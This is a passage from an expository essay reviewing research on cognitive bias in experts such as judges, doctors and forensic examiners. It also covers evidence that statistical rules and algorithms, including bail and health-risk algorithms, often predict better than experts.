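Later studies have supported biased assimilation more consistently than polarisation. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters rated the study that supported their view 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. Participants again said their views had become more extreme. But people may misjudge how much they have changed, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), for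 example, found polarisation in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens, but infrequently.

The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, as everyone read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock therefore ran a larger version, randomly assigning 686 people to read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, one of each, or combinations that included inconclusive studies. Reading two studies in favour rather than two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Support for capital punishment itself moved less, by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. That makes sense if some opponents object on moral grounds, because they can accept that executions deter murder and still oppose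 them.

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 American participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for which political side it favoured. For example, Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policies, and both groups liked a policy better when they thought their own party in Congress backed it.

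The average correlation between political convenience and a favourable judgement was 0.245. For two groups of equal size, that is a Cohen's d of about 0.5. About 69 per cent of people who saw the convenient version would therefore judge it more favourably than the average person who saw the inconvenient one. The effect is a little smaller than the wording effect in the Many Labs replication of the disease problem, and much smaller than the anchoring effect in the same project. The correlations for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) did not differ reliably.

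### How a discount accumulates

Even a moderate bias can lead someone far astray if it affects every piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an investigator wants a suspect to be guilty and starts with odds of 1:1 that he is. One item of evidence is four times as probable if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, so it multiplies the odds by 4. An equally strong item in his favour should divide them by 4, returning the odds to 1:1.

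The investigator gives the incriminating items their proper weight, but finds reasons to doubt the exonerating ones and treats their strength as 2 instead of 4. After one pair, the odds of guilt are 4/2, or 2:1. After five pairs they are 2⁵, or 32:1, a probability of about 97 per cent, although the evidence is balanced. A colleague who wants the suspect to be innocent and makes the opposite error ends at 1:32, or about 3 per cent. If the first investigator discounts the exonerating items only from 4 to 3, the probability of guilt after five pairs is still about 81 per cent.

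Each favourable item still lowers the investigator's estimate of the odds of guilt, so Guess and Coppock's finding that people move towards the evidence is compatible with this kind of discount. To detect a discount, we need to compare how far people move in response to welcome and unwelcome evidence. In the capital punishment experiment, supporters' belief in deterrence fell by 0.36 points for each unwelcome study and rose by 0.12 for each welcome one. Opponents' belief rose by 0.31 for each unwelcome study and fell by 0.20 for each welcome one. If anything, both groups responded more to the evidence they disliked. Part of the reason may be that someone who already answers 6 out of 7 has little room to go higher. Still, a person who rates a study as poor may be giving it more weight than we would expect from the rating.

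### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

People with different prior beliefs may reasonably judge the same study differently. If a study reports that a familiar drug doubles patients' lifespan, a sensible doctor will suspect a mistake, even if she hopes the result is true.

This effect can be large. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder. She thinks that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are flawed and no better than a coin toss. If a study finds no deterrence, she should put the chance that it is sound at 62 per cent. If a study with identical methods finds deterrence, she should put it at 26 per cent. Her ratings would look like those of the Stanford students, even though she has no preference about the answer.

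Her belief about deterrence, however, should not change after one study that reports deterrence and one that reports none. She assumes that a study reports deterrence with probability 0.7 if deterrence is real and 0.3 if it is not. A study that reports deterrence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and one that reports none has a ratio of 3/7, so the two cancel out. If she gave the unwelcome study less weight because she now thought it was probably flawed, she would be counting her prior belief twice. More complicated cases are less clear, and Guess and Coppock point out that Bayesian reasoners' beliefs can even move further apart if they disagree about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

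In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues report that Baron and Jost made this objection to their meta-analysis. They had anticipated it. They grant that prior beliefs are very hard to rule out, but think this explanation is less plausible when researchers match the information closely and ask about its quality instead of its conclusion. The calculation above suggests that asking about quality doesn't help much, since quality is what the reader reassesses.

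Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual study designs often undermine conclusions about motive. Researchers can randomly assign which result a participant reads but not the participant's party, and Democrats and Republicans already hold different beliefs about the facts. A party label on a policy has a similar drawback, because it tells voters something about the policy's likely content.

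Better designs vary the wish while keeping beliefs the same. The experiments on extraversion and the green car did this by assigning the wish at random. Another approach is to compare people who presumably share beliefs but have different stakes. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. The men had probably heard much the same about caffeine as the women, so prior beliefs do not explain the result well.

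So wishes can distort judgement, but we can't tell how much of the partisan bias in the 51 experiments comes from them. Similarly, a doctor who dismisses a surprising AI result may be protecting her pride, or she may have good reason to think the result is wrong.

### Skill with numbers

Dan Kahan and colleagues argued in 2017 that skill at reasoning could make people more prone to motivated reasoning, an idea they called motivated numeracy. They gave Americans a table of results from a trial of a skin cream. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 300 people who used a cream got better, compared with 80 of 100 who did not. The cream looks effective at first because 200 is more than 80, but only 67 per cent of the users improved, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

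People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. Kahan and colleagues also presented a version about whether gun control worked. In that version, numerate liberals tended to get the answer right only when the figures favoured gun control, and numerate conservatives only when the figures went against it. On Kahan's account, people accept the quick answer if it suits them, and those with the skill do the arithmetic when the quick answer doesn't suit them.

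Later studies have weakened this claim considerably. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, cautions that the results "do not seem to replicate all that easily". The studies it lists as not finding the effect include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* by Persson and colleagues (2021), who fixed their methods in advance, and *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues. In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues took account of concerns about the earlier replications and still did not find the effect. These results are evidence against the idea that skill makes partisan bias worse, but they don't show that skill removes it.

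### The bias blind spot

People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace it partly to how people check for bias. People look at what others do and have to gain, but when checking themselves they examine their own thoughts, where they find only the reasons they used. If Kunda is right that motivated reasoning works by collecting plausible reasons, this self-examination will usually miss it.

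The blind spot extends to political allies. When Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average member of each party, Democrats said it fitted Republicans much better, and Republicans said the reverse. But the meta-analysis found about the same amount of bias on both sides.

Intelligence seems to give little protection. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as other people's. So when a doctor or judge sincerely says she has weighed the evidence fairly, that is weak evidence that she has, however able she is. A better test is to give similar professionals matched cases that differ only in which conclusion would suit them, and compare their decisions.

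## Do experts in high-stakes work escape these biases?

When researchers have given professionals matched cases that can reveal bias, many have shown about as much of it as other people, despite their training and experience. These studies are often small, and most use written cases instead of real ones.

### Forensic experts

Forensic psychologists often tell courts how likely an offender is to commit another crime. When the prosecution's experts report higher risks than the defence's, the reason may simply be that lawyers pick experts who already lean their way, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk instruments, and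 deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others into thinking they were working for the defence.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was a Cohen's d of 0.85, which means about 80 per cent of the prosecution's experts would score an offender higher than the average defence expert would. Other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim the effect only for "some" experts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent the participants their scores, and the experts still did not think they were biased.

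Fingerprint examiners have no such client to please, but they may know what the police suspect. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real case years earlier. Each examiner heard that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. Only one still called the pair a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide.

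The experiment had five examiners, no comparison group and an extreme story, so it can't show how often context misleads examiners in ordinary work. Some of the five might have changed their minds without the story. When Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 examiners the same prints again after about seven months, without any story, the examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their match decisions. At that rate, though, four out of five examiners would rarely change their decisions.

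### Judges and the prosecutor's demand

German prosecutors usually end a trial by asking for a particular sentence. In an experiment that Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe in *Anchoring effect*, judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months in the same case. That difference is about a third of the gap between the two demands.

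A judge might reasonably treat a prosecutor's demand as a clue to how serious the crime was. To rule this out, Englich's team said that the demand came from a computer science student. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) went further and used numbers that nobody could take for a clue. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that it was random. Those who saw the higher number gave higher sentences. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews the team's work, including these experiments.

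In another of the experiments, the participants set the sentencing demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Those who threw nine again gave longer sentences, although 79 per cent of all participants said the number was irrelevant to their decision. The participants were junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal cases, though people often say they were judges.

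The samples were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, lists 39 participants and an effect size (d) of 0.71 for the random-demand experiment, and 52 participants and a d of 0.80 for the dice experiment. Across all the studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the average d was 0.91. It fell to 0.62 after a correction for publication bias, which arises because journals prefer studies that find an effect.

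Legal professionals anchored a little less than lay people (d = 0.84 against 0.94), but the difference could easily be chance. The professionals included trainees and some law students as well as judges. Both figures are close to the average of 0.825 that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports for anchoring in general, so legal training seems to give little protection.

Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but much more certain of their sentences. In *Moody experts*, Englich and Soder (2009) found that junior lawyers were also more certain than students of other subjects (6.4 out of 9, compared with 4.8). Yet the lawyers' average sentence was about three months longer when the prosecutor demanded nine months instead of three. The difference was about as large for students in a sad mood, while students in a happy mood gave nearly the same sentence in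 both cases.

As with the disease problem, the inconsistency shows that some of these sentences must be wrong, but not which ones.

### Doctors, wording and the last patient

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 doctors, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other illnesses to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of being alive after five years (34 in 100 against 22), but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after the operation, while none died during radiation. Some participants read how many patients would live and others read how many would die.

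All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read about survival. Tversky and Kahneman later reported that 18 per cent of respondents preferred radiation in the survival version and 44 per cent in the mortality version, and that the doctors were no less affected than the patients. This shift of 26 percentage points is about as large as the one in the Many Labs replication of the disease problem. However, the doctors were imagining that they were ill and choosing for themselves. A surgeon who recommends operations every week can draw on colleagues, guidelines and experience with earlier patients, and may depend less on the wording of one summary.

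Dan Ly (2021) used hospital records to follow 7,370 emergency doctors in American veterans' hospitals through more than 400,000 visits by patients who were short of breath. The doctors tested about 9 per cent of these patients for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can cause shortness of breath. For ten days after a doctor saw a patient with an embolism, that doctor's testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, and then it returned to normal.

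Embolisms aren't contagious, so one case should hardly change a doctor's estimate for the next patient. Availability probably explains the extra tests, since a recent case comes easily to mind. The effect is much smaller than those in the anchoring experiments, though it comes from real decisions. We can't call the extra tests a mistake without knowing how many clots they found. If doctors normally test too little, the recent case may have moved their testing towards the right rate.

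### Noise audits

Professionals also disagree with one another. In Englich's experiments, experienced judges read the same case files, and their decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months for shoplifting and from acquittal to five and a half years for rape. A noise audit measures this disagreement by giving many professionals the same set of cases.

In the insurance audit that Kahneman recalled, researchers compared underwriters in pairs, dividing the difference between their two premiums by the average of the two. The typical difference was about 55 per cent. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200, which is 55 per cent of their average, $13,100.

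*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a 1981 audit in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 invented cases. The average prison sentence was 7.0 years. Different judges' sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years, so two judges picked at random would differ by nearly four years on average.

The spread had two parts of equal size. Judges differed in overall severity, with a standard deviation of 2.4 years. They also differed in which kinds of case they punished more or less than their own average, again with a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Variances add, so the total is √(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years. Telling the harsh judges to be more lenient would remove at most the first part. A standard deviation of 2.4 years would remain, because judges would still disagree about whether, say, a fraud deserves more than a robbery.

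The judges in this audit read short summaries. In a real trial they would learn more about each defendant, which might help them agree or give them more to disagree about.

### The hungry judges

The most famous evidence against human judges is among the most disputed. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who led parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end. After a break, the share returned to about 65 per cent. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for the crime, the time served and earlier prison terms. They cautiously suggested that making a series of decisions tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

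This explanation holds only if the cases heard before a break are similar to those heard after it. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) concluded that the order was not random, based on data from 227 more decisions and interviews with lawyers, prison staff and a judge from one of the panels. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Collins, in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, describes a similar custom in a court he knew, where senior lawyers went first although no formal rule required it.

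In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011), Danziger and colleagues reported that the decline in favorable rulings persisted after they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. But they did not say whether the decline was still as steep, as Glöckner notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016).

Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce the same pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2 for refusals. Suppose that a judge with five minutes left before lunch starts a case only if it looks short enough to finish. In Glöckner's simulation, 12 per cent of the favourable cases would fit into that time and 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. Overall, 36 per cent of cases are favourable, so among those the judge starts the share is

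(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13 per cent.

The judge leaves longer cases until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings then. This explanation assumes that the judge can guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this assumption, a decline of only about 15 per cent remained, and it came from the way the original analysis dropped the last few cases of each session.

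The size of the effect is suspicious too. Glöckner converts the fall to a d of 1.96, whereas 23 laboratories found a d of only 0.04 when they tested a total of 2,142 people for the supposed effect of mental fatigue. Lakens argues in *Impossibly hungry judges* (2017) that no plausible psychological mechanism is strong enough to produce such a pattern and that we should dismiss the finding. Hunger or fatigue is unlikely to explain most of a fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing, although real fatigue may well be stronger than the laboratory kind, and judges may still become somewhat harsher as they tire.

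If the order of the cases explains the pattern in this study, an AI that judged every case perfectly on its merits would also grant fewer requests just before lunch. The study would then not support the argument that courts should use AI because computers don't get hungry.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that research on bias gives too bleak a picture of human judgement. In his view, whether a heuristic is good depends on the environment in which it is used. One of his examples is the airliner that lost both engines over New York in 2009. To judge whether they could glide to an airport, the pilots could watch a fixed point such as the control tower. If the point rose in the windscreen, the plane would come down short of it. This rule ignores speed, wind and altitude, and it is quick and reliable.

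His argument also applies to some uses of anchors. In a real court the prosecutor has read the file, so a busy judge who stays near the prosecutor's demand may do quite well. But the shortcut is dangerous because it gives one side influence over the sentence, and the experiments with random numbers suggest that judges can't stop using it when the number carries no information.

Kahneman, who spent decades documenting errors, and Klein, who studied the skill of fire commanders, worked out where they agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*. They concluded that an intuition is likely to be skilled only if two conditions hold. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice with prompt, clear feedback. High-stakes tasks differ widely on both:

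| Task | Regular cues? | Prompt feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a patient stable under anaesthetic | Yes | Yes, often within seconds |
| Judging whether a burning floor will hold | Mostly | Usually |
| Looking for early cancer on a scan | Yes | Often late, and seldom for missed tumours |
| Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend | Weak | Years later, and only for those released |
| Choosing the length of a sentence | No outcome shows the right length | No |

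One profession can include both tasks that give quick feedback and tasks that give little or none. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never learn whether the patient was well ten years later. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts often don't notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. The judges in Englich's experiments, for example, became more confident without becoming less biased.

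### Reducing bias in people

Warning people about anchoring does not reduce it, according to the research Englich reviews. Practice with feedback works better. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game that let players show several biases and then explained their mistakes. It reduced bias by about 32 per cent immediately and about 24 per cent two to three months later. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave similar training to business students, who later worked on a case in class without knowing it was a test. Trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first theory.

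Medical training has a more mixed record. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught senior medical students to recognise biases and to pause and consider other diagnoses, but the students made no fewer errors than untrained ones. Gigerenzer's approach is to teach doctors to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 10 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 9 of the 10 test positive, as do 89 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive then has a 9 in 98 chance, or about 9 per cent, of having cancer. When 160 gynaecologists received this information as percentages, only 21 per cent chose the best answer. After they had learned the method, 87 per cent did. In a separate study by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, students who had learned it could still use it about three months later.

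Checklists mainly help with forgotten steps. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of operations when eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical checklist. But after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced one, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been chance. Staff may tick the boxes without doing the checks.

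Another option is to change what the expert sees, and when. Dror recommends that fingerprint examiners record the features of the print from the crime scene before they look at the suspect's, and that nobody tell them about a confession. Neither step requires examiners to notice their own bias. Englich suggests that defendants might do better if the defence spoke before the prosecutor, because the prosecutor's number also pulls the defence lawyer's recommendation towards it. It is less clear whether a second number helps once the first has been given, because Bystranowski and colleagues found weaker anchoring with a counter-offer in one type of experiment but not in the other.

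Rules can also narrow the differences between experts. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) estimated that the expected gap between two American federal judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 to 3.9 months after sentencing guidelines became binding in the late 1980s. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and Crystal Yang later found that differences between judges had roughly doubled. Many judges had disliked the binding version because it could force them to give the same sentence to defendants whose circumstances they considered very different.

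## Do statistical rules and AI systems judge better than experts?

Sentencing guidelines only narrow a judge's options. Letting a formula make the prediction goes further, and researchers began testing formulas against experts almost a century ago.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over and forms an overall impression. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines them. The rule did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), which corrects one study that Meehl had first scored in the experts' favor.

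One early comparison of a statistical rule with expert judgement came from Illinois prisons. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

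### How large the lead is

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing experts with statistical rules, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to business failure. They counted a study as a win only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard the rules won 64 times, the experts won 8 times, and the other 64 studies were roughly ties. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found the rules about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts' experience made no difference to this pattern.

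Statistical rules usually did as well as experts or better, and experts seldom did clearly better. Grove and Meehl thought ties should count in favour of the rule because it is usually cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason to use the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is more accurate, so "rules beat experts" is too strong a summary.

The experts did worse overall even though, in most of the studies, they had all the information the rule used and more. The rule never had more information than the experts. Theodore Sarbin (1943), for example, asked college counsellors to predict students' grades. The counsellors had test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page form, and they interviewed each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Interviews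 may even hurt experts' predictions, since Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to the rules when the information included an interview.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples in which employers or colleges had used both statistical rules and expert judgement. For job performance, the average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.44 for rules and 0.28 for experts. For college grades, it was 0.58 for rules and 0.48 for experts. Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap in job performance as an improvement of more than 50 per cent. The gap looks smaller when measured by how often each method would pick the better of two random applicants. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule would do so about 65 per cent of the time and the experts about 59 per cent,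 so both would often be wrong. On two of the five outcomes, the rule's lead disappeared under the strictest correction for having fitted the rule to past data.

All these studies needed an outcome that somebody could measure, so they don't cover tasks such as choosing a fair sentence.

### Why simple rules do so well

Most of these rules are linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Researchers usually choose the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that much cruder weights also work.

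One crude method is to copy the expert. A researcher finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's predictions, then uses this "model of the judge" in the judge's place. Dawes also tried weights that were random except that each fact counted in the right direction, and he tried equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in five studies. The last column is for weights that researchers fitted to some cases and tested on others.

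| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
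| Values that a formula gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

It seems odd that a copy of the judge should beat the judge. The copy contains nothing except the judge's own average weights, but it applies them in the same way every time. A real judge gives school grades more weight for one applicant and less for the next. If these departures carry no information, then

judge's correlation with the outcome = model's correlation with the outcome × judge's correlation with the model

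For example, if the model correlates 0.5 with the outcome and the judge correlates 0.7 with the model, the judge's predictions correlate only 0.35 with the outcome, and noise accounts for the lost accuracy.

Random weights did about as well as the copies, so the judges' particular weights added little either. Changing the weights often changes the ranking very little. For example, if two facts, X and Y, are uncorrelated and on the same scale, a rule that counts Y double (X + 2Y) and a rule that counts X double (2X + Y) give scores that correlate 0.8. The correlation is even higher if X and Y are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are.

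Equal weights even beat fitted ones in three of the four studies with figures for both. With few past cases, fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes suggests having at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before trusting fitted weights. With plenty of data it makes sense to fit the weights, and Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights gave the best results across their 136 studies.

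Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. His best example is a study by Hillel Einhorn (1972), in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

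Some experts may judge better than a statistical rule even when the average expert does not. In one study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 per cent of the time on average, while predictions based on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80 per cent of the time. Nine officers did better than the ratio, but some of them were probably lucky, and a bank could only find out which by testing them on new firms.

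### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known reason for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data, and any sensible person would disregard its forecast.

Doctors and judges come across such facts, and when they notice them they can improve on any rule that leaves them out. But experts also think they have found such facts when they haven't. When an expert and a rule disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right, so overriding the rule raises accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the disagreements.

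Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. In 10 of the other 200, the expert knows a decisive fact and correctly overrules the rule, which raises the number of correct judgements to 810. But the expert also overrules the rule on a hunch in 90 other cases, and is right in 27 of them. The rule would have been right in the remaining 63. The total is now 800 + 10 + 27 − 63 = 774, because the hunches lost a net 36 correct judgements and the decisive facts added only 10.

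Real experts seem to be in roughly this position. Kuncel and colleagues report that, in earlier research, judges' insights beyond a linear rule typically added little or nothing. That is an average, so it could hide a few excellent corrections among many bad ones. A good exception, like a broken leg, is easy to verify and has an obvious effect on the outcome. An impression that someone seemed sincere is hard to verify, and its effect on the outcome is unclear. If a kind of exception keeps coming up, Grove and Meehl suggest adding it to the formula.

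### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail decisions come close to the fairest test of a modern algorithm because they are real decisions with grave consequences and plenty of data. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and they are supposed to base the decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

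For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City. It estimated each defendant's risk from age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court. Mullainathan, a co-author, later summarised the study as showing that judges released many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

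One objection is that nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A judge may have jailed a man with a short record because he made threats in the courtroom that weren't recorded in his file. His file would look just like those of defendants who were released and behaved well. An algorithm would wrongly classify him as safe, and researchers couldn't detect the mistake because he was jailed.

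Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by noticing that, although we can't check the algorithm's advice to release someone whom a judge jailed, we can check its advice to jail someone whom a judge released, because we know what that person went on to do. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose that two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 150 fail to appear. The strict one releases 800, of whom 130 fail to appear. An algorithm then selects, from the lenient judge's 900, the 100 with the highest predicted risk to be jailed. The lenient judge released all 100, so their outcomes are in the court's records and don't have to be guessed. Fifty of them failed to appear. Jailing them would have left 800 people free, as many as the strict judge released, but with 100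 failures to appear instead of 130.

In the real data, the algorithm did better than the stricter judges, who had jailed many low-risk defendants along with the high-risk ones. The researchers then simulated replacing the judges with the algorithm. Crime fell by up to about 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to about 42 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges, because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar files.

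Judges may have other aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities, and an algorithm that ignores those aims could appear to outperform judges while doing worse on them. When Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this in simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve such gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

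They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, much as Dawes had built models of judges. The results suggested that judges were treating noise as a signal, and that what they saw in the courtroom but not in the file misled them more often than it helped.

This is the strongest evidence here that an algorithm can beat experienced professionals at a high-stakes prediction, but it comes from a simulation. In a real court, judges who use such a tool see its advice and decide for themselves, so the results could be quite different.

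### Predicting the wrong thing

Mullainathan also co-wrote the best-known warning about such algorithms, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), with Ziad Obermeyer and two colleagues. They examined a widely used commercial program that helps American health systems find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

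The program predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* notes that the cost predictions were accurate. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of other patients who were equally ill. If two patients have the same heart disease and one can't easily get to a specialist, that patient's care costs less and he gets a lower score, although he may need the extra help more.

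Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan worked, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 per cent.)

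To find this problem, someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. The usual test of accuracy would have missed it because the program predicted cost well. More data or a more powerful algorithm would only have made those predictions more precise. Bail algorithms that predict new arrests have a similar weakness, because arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A missed court date is a safer target because the court records it directly.

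But this kind of mistake is easier to find and repair in a program than in a person. The researchers could compare thousands of scores with patients' actual health, and the manufacturer could change the program's target. If a doctor unconsciously judges need by how often patients come in, nobody can look that up.

### Language models as diagnosticians

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if it always gave the same prediction from the same data, which a chatbot may not do. We therefore can't assume that the results of the 136 studies they reviewed apply to language models, which need their own tests.

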